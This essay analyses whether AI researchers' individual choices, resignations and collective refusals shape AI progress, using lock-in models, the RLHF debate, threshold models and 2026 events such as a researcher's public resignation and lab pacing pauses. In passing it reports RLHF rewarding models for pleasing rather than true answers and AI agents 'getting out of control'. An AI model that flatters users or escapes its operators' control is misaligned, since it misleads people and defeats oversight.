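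When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites this small difference as a reason for going ahead. So the fears about GPT-2 were probably exaggerated, but its release is poor evidence about whether delay would help with a more dangerous model that fewer groups could afford to copy.

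Frontier labs have since become far more secretive about their methods. Google published the transformer openly, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 gave the model's size and design. But OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, design, data and training method, citing both competition and safety as reasons. OpenAI was just as guarded about o1. By 2026 labs still published measurements and safety research, and some, like DeepSeek, described their training methods, but outsiders depended on what each company chose to reveal. For example, readers of METR's study of Anthropic saw only a redacted version.

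Szilard could keep a result from everyone by not publishing it. A lab employee today has less control, because her contract normally gives the company her results, and the company can use them without publishing anything. To keep a method out of use, she would have to avoid developing it or not tell her employer about it. A company's secrecy may still slow its rivals, but employees who change jobs take much of what they know with them.

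### How an early lead becomes permanent

After the war, the US Navy chose ordinary water as the moderator for its submarine reactors. American companies used that experience to build power stations, and similar designs came to dominate the world market. The economist W. Brian Arthur used reactors as an example in his 1989 article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Some technologies have increasing returns, meaning that they become more attractive as more people use them, because makers learn from experience and suppliers adapt. The early choices of a few people can then determine what everyone uses later, which Arthur called lock-in.

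His model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of user, who arrive one at a time in random order. Suppose one type initially values A at 10 and B at 8, and the other values A at 8 and B at 10. Each person who adopts a technology raises its value to later users by 0.5. Once A has five more users than B, adoption has added 2.5 more to A's value than to B's. That is more than the 2 points by which some users initially prefer B, so everyone who arrives afterward chooses A.

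With these numbers, one technology takes over after an average of 25 users. If A is ahead by *d* users before that point, its chance of winning is

(5 + *d*) / 10

The first user therefore has a lot of influence. Picking A instead of B raises A's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. Once A leads by 50, one more person choosing B changes nothing. It would take 47 people in a row choosing B to bring the lead below four, where B would again be worth choosing for those who prefer it, and the first of them would give up at least 23 points of value. Without increasing returns, the two types of user would keep choosing different technologies, and no early choice would affect anyone else.

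The technology that wins may not be the one that would have become best, since each user considers only what the options are worth today. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that serious mistakes of this kind are rare, because if a rival technology were much better, somebody could make money by subsidising the switch. They showed that the evidence for the most famous example, the supposed inferiority of the QWERTY keyboard, was weak. Their argument implies a limit on how bad a locked-in technology can be, but it applies less well when the harm falls on people who are not customers, because nobody profits from preventing that harm.

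### Machine tools and the hardware lottery

In Arthur's model, chance decides who arrives first, but the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) describes a case in which powerful institutions decided. There were two ways of automating metal-cutting machine tools. In record-playback, which General Electric developed in the 1940s, the machine recorded the motions as a skilled machinist made one part, then repeated them. In numerical control, programmers calculated the motions from a drawing, so the knowledge moved from the workshop to an office.

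Numerical control won out over record-playback, and Noble denies that it won simply because it was better. The US Air Force paid for its development at MIT and then bought more than a hundred of the machines for its contractors. It also backed a programming language that needed computers too expensive for small workshops. Managers liked the prospect of depending less on machinists. However, the Air Force also wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that no machinist could easily cut by hand, and record-playback was poorly suited to making them. Noble's evidence therefore supports the claim that the choice had political causes more strongly than the claim that both methods would have worked equally well.

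The outcome was also less permanent than it looked. When small, cheap computers became available in the 1970s, manufacturers could put them on the machines themselves, and machinists in some workshops began to write or edit the programs. Japanese companies did very well with simpler machines for the smaller firms that the Air Force's approach had neglected.

AI research depends on its tools in a similar way. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Ordinary processors held neural networks back for decades because they were slow at the large matrix multiplications these networks need. Then researchers found that graphics chips, designed for video games, did these calculations very well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor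 cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

The transformer fits these chips because, unlike the older LSTM, it processes all the words of a training text in parallel. Companies now design chips and software for transformers, which lowers the cost of the next transformer relative to any rival design. Hooker warned that this specialisation makes it more expensive to stray from the mainstream. A small group with a promising alternative has to beat the transformer on hardware designed for transformers. The best design for a given chip may also be the best overall, but nobody can tell without paying for a large trial of the alternatives.

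### RLHF and the arrival of the chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a recent design choice by a few people that may have changed both the pace and direction of AI. Raters compare two of a model's answers and say which is better. Developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the method could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. Christiano hoped it would help people control AI systems whose goals nobody could write down.

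Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made language models much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI reported that raters preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, that November.

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more important. He expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to speeding up the field to be small, because they were a small share of it and were not trying to speed it up. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would at best have created an overhang, meaning unused ability that someone could release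 suddenly later.

Critics of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought it underestimated ChatGPT's effect. One commenter guessed that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, mostly because of RLHF. Someone replied that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, or 2% to 5%. They estimated that this would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic answered that money aimed directly at general AI might count three to five times as much, which would raise the estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten.

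They also disagreed about what had made ChatGPT popular. Some credited its free and convenient interface. The critic thought RLHF mattered and that imitation training was an inadequate substitute, pointing to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and had apparently been through imitation training but not RLHF. This would be good evidence, but it rested on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model. A commenter in the same discussion named John Schulman as someone else who would have developed RLHF, since his team built ChatGPT and he already specialised in reinforcement learning. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation.

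Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, they did harm by speeding up AI. This is a false dilemma because, as a reply pointed out, doing something sooner or differently also matters. But it does show how tempting it is to take credit for RLHF's benefits while treating its harms as inevitable. An honest estimate has to make the same assumption about how likely others were to develop RLHF when counting both.

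I find a delay of weeks or a few months more plausible than a delay of years, since several labs had strong language models by 2022 and good reason to make them useful. But these estimates date from early 2023, before most of the investment that followed ChatGPT, and they can't rule out a larger effect. The effect on direction is easier to see. RLHF helped make the obliging general-purpose assistant the standard form of AI product, and it rewarded models for giving answers people liked, whether or not they were true.

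### When competition undoes a choice

Labs did not get locked into that algorithm. From 2022 Anthropic replaced many of the human judgements with those of an AI model that followed written principles. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found a way to train on people's preferences without a separate scoring model. For mathematics and programming, labs increasingly used computers to check answers and rewarded the correct ones. A lab can change its training method without requiring customers to change anything, and it benefits immediately if the new method works better, so competing labs keep replacing their techniques.

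The assistant has lasted longer. Users expect it, other companies have built products around it, and each conversation can supply data for improving it. A lab that sold something quite different would give up those advantages, as the first person to return to B does in Arthur's model. Safeguards that cost money and mainly protect outsiders are more fragile than either, and are likely to survive competition only if customers, insurers or the law require them.

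Staff, rather than executives, often make the early choices. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist, argues that a small number of committed employees can influence what a lab builds and how it tests new models, though perhaps none could stop a release alone. That seems right for a test or data format that colleagues adopt by default. Such a choice is easy to make well at the start, but an employee who wants to change it later has to persuade everyone who relies on it. The moment is hard to recognise, because the first user in Arthur's model can't know that she and about 24 others will settle the matter for everyone after them.

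## What a public resignation can do

An employee who has failed to change a lab's plans from inside can still resign and explain why publicly. A public resignation has a labour effect (the work that the lab and the field lose) and an information effect (what other people do differently because of what they learn).

The labour effect of a resignation is usually tiny. On plausible assumptions, an average researcher who leaves AI altogether delays the field by between 11 and 105 minutes over five years. The information effect is close to zero for most resignations, because hardly anyone hears of them, but it can be large if the news moves a chief executive or a legislature to act. It can also backfire, since an investor who hears that AI may soon be powerful enough to destroy humanity may decide to invest in it.

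### Why it helps to give something up

Anyone can post a warning about AI, including people who only want attention. Suppose an outsider thinks a certain researcher is as likely as not to believe that AI is extremely dangerous. If posting a warning costs nothing, perhaps 40% of the researchers who believe this would post one, and so would 20% of those who don't. The odds that a researcher who posts a warning means it are then 2 to 1. If posting one means giving up a fortune in shares, perhaps only 5% of the believers and 0.25% of the others would do it, and the odds rise to 20 to 1. Economists call such a warning a costly signal, and it is more convincing because the cost deters insincere people more than sincere ones.

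What a researcher gives up by resigning shows that she is sincere, but she may still be mistaken, and her views may be unusual. A lab with 2,000 researchers probably employs a few who are far more frightened than the rest, and they are the most likely to resign, so one resignation is little evidence of what the typical researcher thinks. Colleagues who stay can provide more evidence by publicly agreeing or disagreeing with her.

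### Why most warnings go nowhere

Suppose 10,000 people see a warning, and each person who sees it brings it to the attention of *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, the total audience is

10,000 / (1 − *R*)

That is 20,000 people when *R* is 0.5 and 100,000 when it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the audience keeps growing until so many people have seen the warning that each new viewer passes it on to fewer than one new person on average.

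*R* depends on the message and on how many people already care about the subject, because they are the ones who will pass it on. If the public becomes a little more worried and *R* rises from 0.9 to 1.1, a warning that would have reached 100,000 people can reach about 18% of the population, or roughly 60 million people in the United States. The same warning from the same person may therefore have hardly any effect one year and a very large effect the next.

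### Wiener and Rotblat

In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published "A Scientist Rebels", a letter by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. During the war Wiener had worked out how to predict an aircraft's path so that gunners could aim ahead of it. A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of his report on this work. Wiener refused, and announced that he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of militarists.

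Wiener pointed out that the government owned the report and could supply it. The report came out as a book in 1949, and missile research went on without him. Einstein praised his stand and hoped that other prominent scientists would do the same, but few did. The Cold War was beginning, and a public that feared the Soviet Union had little interest in building fewer weapons.

Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project in December 1944 conveyed almost no information at the time. Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Security officers wrongly suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reasons, and they heard instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The project tested a bomb seven months later, and Rotblat did not publish a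 full account until 1985.

Rotblat's later work mattered more than his absence. He moved into medical physics, signed the 1955 manifesto in which Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear war, and helped organise a meeting of 22 scientists in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. The Pugwash conferences gave Soviet and Western scientists a private place to discuss arms control, and they contributed to the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

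Governments had their own reasons for signing such treaties, so it is hard to say how much Pugwash contributed. Scientists could also take part without having left the bomb project early. Leo Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, who had both worked on the bomb until the end of the war, came to the first meeting.

### Hinton and the OpenAI departures

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. Google lost little labour when he left, and he gave up little money. People listened because of his standing in the field and because he was casting doubt on his own life's work.

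Geoffrey Hinton announced his resignation from Google in May 2023. Later that month he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government held an international summit on AI safety. Hinton probably made it easier for politicians to take the subject seriously, but ChatGPT had already alarmed many people, and an open letter in March had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading lab slowed down, and Google released Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, that December.

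Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

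In May, soon after Sutskever and Leike left, the news site Vox reported on these agreements. Within days, OpenAI dropped them and let former employees keep their shares, so Kokotajlo kept his. His warning was just as credible, because he had been ready to lose them. The change also meant that the next person to speak out would face less financial risk. In June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking the labs to let staff warn the public about risks.

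None of this visibly slowed OpenAI, which released its preview of o1 in September. The longer-term effects came through Kokotajlo's later work. He founded a research group, the AI Futures Project, and in 2025 co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which also describes the group's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo's departure also made an impression on Jacob Coxon, a younger colleague at OpenAI.

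### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician who worked on pretraining, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..."

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researcher compared his two employers. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, in his view, but they were racing to be first because they thought no rival would be as responsible. He also challenged the claim that AI is inevitable, asking researchers at the labs whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different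 conditions.

Coxon wrote that recent incidents had made an agreement between American labs more feasible, according to a translation of his posts in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ (*Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*). He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon told Mills that he had left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to skip steps later. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping to justify pushing ahead.

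Many people called him a whistleblower, but Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejected the word because he had only repeated in public what researchers said in private. His resignation therefore provided evidence about what people at the labs believed, but hardly any about what their models could do.

Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic quickly confirmed part of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Their statements are some evidence that Coxon's level of worry was not unusual at Anthropic, although both men work on safety and may worry more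 than other staff.

Hubinger's number was familiar to specialists. Nolan points out that machine-learning researchers in a 2022 survey typically gave a 10% chance of an extinction-level disaster when asked about humans losing control of AI. But the survey was anonymous, and few voters had read it. At the labs, the news was that someone had finally gone public. The Irish Times quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote to colleagues that Coxon "took the group chat public". Over the next few days, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke out under their own names. Many had known their colleagues were worried, and now the worry was closer to being common knowledge.

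Coxon's post had drawn more than 115 million views by the evening after he resigned. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that warnings about AI had failed to spread for years, but that the public became more receptive during 2026 as AI systems caused security incidents and made breakthroughs in mathematics. Lambert, an AI researcher, considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing but still thought Coxon was sincere.

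A comparison with another Anthropic employee partly supports this explanation. Joe Benton, who had been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon at school, left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. He too later wrote that humanity might not survive the race to build machines smarter than people. His departure did not cause a similar uproar, although the public was about as worried in late August as it was in early September. Public opinion may determine whether a warning can spread, but luck, wording and publicity also affect which one does.

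### The chief executives respond

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He did not mean that they should stop training models. In 2023, he had seen little sense in a pause because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

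His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether the lab was keeping its promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because competition law might otherwise forbid such an agreement. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for its rivals.

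Elon Musk wrote within about an hour that Amodei was right. Sam Altman agreed early that afternoon and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction that evening. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Berkowitz also quotes Amodei's own caveat that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them.

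The governments that Amodei needed for the second and third steps were much less receptive. On the Monday, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, and Vice President Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like a "Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, thought emergency legislation would make the US lose the race to China. China's Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

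### Doubts about motives

Vance shares an old suspicion that large companies may welcome regulation that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic meant what they said, they could slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't slow down, he wrote, the public would know that they had wanted to capture the regulator or influence the election.

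Other critics saw an organised campaign. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Some of them worked for nonprofits that had long warned of catastrophe, and they helped spread his posts. Lambert adds that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal beforehand, and that Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert concludes that people took advantage of an opportunity but did not run a mass political campaign, since nobody involved expected the posts to spread so widely.

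Someone who resigned with the same words as Coxon, but without a newspaper story and a network of supporters, would probably reach a smaller audience. The publicity has little bearing on whether Coxon was sincere or right, and most people with something to announce try to get it noticed.

A third suspicion is that frightening talk is good marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. This suspicion fits Coxon badly, because he gave up shares that such marketing would have made more valuable. It is harder to rule out for the companies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had already called in June for the world to have the option of slowing down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes a mathematician, Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei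 wanted to keep going at full speed. Whether he was right depends on what Anthropic and its rivals did next.

### What the labs had done by December

OpenAI had begun to slow down before Coxon resigned. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company had also started to monitor its models more closely, which took computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work required. Yet on 28 August, according to Nolan, OpenAI began to train a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. According to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026), the company paused training of its latest models again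 in late September, amid more reports of AI agents getting out of control.

Anthropic's main step became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment work. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei asked for a law with five elements, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but he also wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody's choices matter.

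Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know there was a delay, since only the company knew the original date. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, five weeks before the essay made headlines. The blogger accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the products Anthropic was selling that autumn all arrived on time. Those releases are limited evidence against a delay, because postponing pretraining in November holds back models that customers would not have seen until 2027.

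Outside evaluators could eventually answer the question about dates. Anthropic has begun to work with some. Amodei writes that the White House has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry, so the administration has moved somewhat from its first reaction. However, the blogger thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

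Meanwhile, the labs kept releasing models. Anthropic released one ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, and Google DeepMind announced new models for controlling robots. The labs had partly passed Sacks's test, because two of them held back some training without any law requiring it, but all of them kept competing.

No published measure showed AI progress slowing by early December. In METR's study, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as a year before, and figures OpenAI published in November showed its pretraining loss still falling quickly. These results mostly reflect work the labs did before September, so they can't show whether the delays will have an effect. If Anthropic's delay does have one, it should be a later release in 2027, which outsiders will find hard to distinguish from an ordinary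 hold-up.

### How much the resignation caused

The labs had been moving towards a slowdown all summer, so although Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's post, the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. In July, OpenAI's models were involved in a serious security incident at the AI company Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI research. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the labs could not responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The same day, two days before most people had heard of Coxon, the novelist Robin Sloan remarked in *Pacing consensus* (2026) on an emerging consensus.

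The resignation could have contributed more to some of the later events than to others.

| What happened | Causes already present | Likely part played by the resignation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | The July incident and signs that its next model could be a dangerous hacker | None, as it came three weeks earlier |
| OpenAI's decision not to sell shares to the public in 2026 | OpenAI had reportedly considered waiting since June | Small |
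| Amodei's first essay and the support for it | Faster progress, the July incident and weeks of discussion at OpenAI | Probably the timing, and perhaps Musk's support |
| OpenAI's second pause | More reports of agents out of control | Unclear |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | Worries about theft and alignment | Unclear |
| Employees and members of Congress speaking out | Private worry and the staff letter | Large |

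Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, the acceleration of AI since the summer and the July incident, and neither was a resignation. People don't always know or reveal what changed their minds, and a chief executive has little reason to credit an employee who has just quit. But Anthropic probably didn't design a plan to admit outside evaluators from scratch in four days. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", and Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount* dates the first reports of a postponed share sale to June.

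The evidence is better for the effect on people other than executives. Within hours, researchers who had kept quiet began to post under their own names, and some of them cited Coxon. Employees urged their bosses to pause. Senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations. All of this made it harder to do nothing, and easier for each chief executive to call for a slowdown without looking weak.

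Lambert's comparison with dry ground suggests another limit on Coxon's influence. If the public was ready to be alarmed, something else would probably have alarmed it, perhaps within weeks, because many employees were worried and AI systems were often causing incidents. Coxon may have been as replaceable as many inventors are. In that case, Coxon mainly changed when the alarm spread. The timing still mattered, because congressional elections were less than two months away and Xi Jinping was due at the White House on 24 September.

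However, even a small share of the credit for the delay could outweigh the loss of his labour. Suppose Anthropic's six-week delay sets the whole field back by a quarter of that time, or about ten and a half days, because the other labs carry on. If the resignation raised the chance of the delay by one percentage point, its expected effect was to set the field back by two and a half hours. That is more than the hour and three quarters at the top of the range for an average researcher who leaves AI for good. The field might lose much less than ten days if rivals take Anthropic's place, and Coxon may have had no influence on the decision. But someone in his position who considers only the work they would stop doing is leaving out what could easily be the larger effect.

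## What happens when many researchers refuse together

A lab can replace one researcher who refuses to work on AI, but it could not keep going if most of its researchers stopped on the same day. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1986 appeal to computer professionals relied on this difference, although it did not explain how they could all stop at once. Refusing early is risky, so many people will refuse only after they see others do it. If everyone waits, no one refuses, even in a lab where most people would like to.

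### One missing person in a crowd of a hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) studied this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. In his example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

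Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would report a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second. Granovetter concluded that what a group does is a poor guide to what its members want.

He also considered crowds of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve. If the average threshold is 25, the outcome depends on how much the thresholds vary.

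| Standard deviation of the thresholds | People who end up joining |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 |
| 12 | About 4 |
| 13 | Nearly all 100 |

People are equally willing on average in all three crowds, but a wider spread of willingness helps because a few more people will act first or second.

The model is crude, since in an AI lab a chief scientist's refusal would influence more people than a new recruit's, and managers can talk to anyone who is wavering. But it suggests that the small number of AI researchers who have refused to work is weak evidence of how many would refuse alongside others.

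### Pledges that take effect only if others join

In Granovetter's second crowd, all 100 people would riot if they started together, because each would see 99 others rioting, which is enough for even the most cautious. They fail only because they act one at a time. If each privately told a trusted organiser her threshold, the organiser could work out that acting together would meet everyone's threshold, and then signal them to start.

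A conditional pledge, such as "I will stop if 300 of my colleagues do", can solve the same problem. Suppose a researcher values a successful joint refusal at 5, in whatever units she likes, and losing her job for nothing at −10. Let *p* be the chance that 300 colleagues will refuse. If she refuses without waiting to find out, her expected payoff is

5*p* − 10(1 − *p*)

which is positive only if *p* is more than two thirds. If she makes a pledge instead, she stops work only once 300 others have pledged too. She no longer risks losing her job for nothing, so her expected payoff is 5*p*, which is positive however small *p* is. If an unsuccessful pledge would annoy her employer, at a cost of 1 to her, *p* has to be more than one in six.

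These calculations assume people keep their pledges. A researcher who wants her colleagues to stop but wants to keep her own salary has a reason to sign and then carry on working. If most of the staff feel that way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and pledges won't be enough. The number of pledges also has to be common knowledge, because a researcher who doubts that the others have seen the total will doubt that they will act on it.

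### Who took over Project Maven

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About a dozen employees resigned. As TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* recounts, Google let the contract expire and published principles for its use of AI, which ruled out weapons.

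The protest may have delayed Maven a little, but it mainly changed who built it. Other contractors, most prominently Palantir, continued the work. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, Maven has since allowed 20 people to do military targeting work that used to take 2,000. In March 2026 the Pentagon demonstrated a version that can manage every step from choosing a target to using lethal force.

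The change at Google lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis and a colleague partly attributed the revision to global competition for leadership in AI. Employees had changed one company's policy, but its competitors were still willing to do the work, which eventually gave Google a reason to reverse the change.

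### The threat that restored Altman

OpenAI's staff had far more success in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

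This is the best evidence that a lab's employees can overrule the people formally in charge, but it is much weaker evidence that they could stop the lab from building something. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they risked little by leaving, and many stood to lose money on a planned sale of their shares if OpenAI fell apart. They were also threatening to do the same work somewhere else. Employees who wanted to stop that work could not expect a rival to hire them all at the same pay, so their thresholds would probably be higher.

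### Letters that cross company lines

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their companies to keep the same limits. They wrote that officials were trying to make each company fear that another would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted by TechRadar.

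The letter was thus meant to create common knowledge. OpenAI still signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. The employees may have helped secure those terms, but OpenAI also had to consider its customers and the press.

A much broader statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July. In it, employees of frontier labs warned that automated AI research could make AI improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical methods and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

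The statement did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Business Standard made this clear, but ABC11's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), did not. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

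The number of signatories grew quickly, from 1,134 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) to 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Only 13 current and former employees had signed the June 2024 letter on the right to warn the public, which The Spokesman-Review described as coming from "a handful" of people. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces one reader's estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening.

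| Company | Signatories | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn shows only roughly who works where, and its totals include sales and administrative staff. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Those who signed included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, as well as Dario Amodei.

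Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Because their employers supported the statement, employees of these companies took little risk by signing, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would give up a salary. The signatories also did not promise to do anything themselves. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause had already shown that a signature can mean little. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, it drew more than 30,000 signatures, including that of Elon Musk, who went on to found a rival AI lab.

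The statement could show researchers how many others shared their worry. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Both comments fit an assurance game, in which people hold back if they expect others to do so, but they don't prove that the labs are in one.

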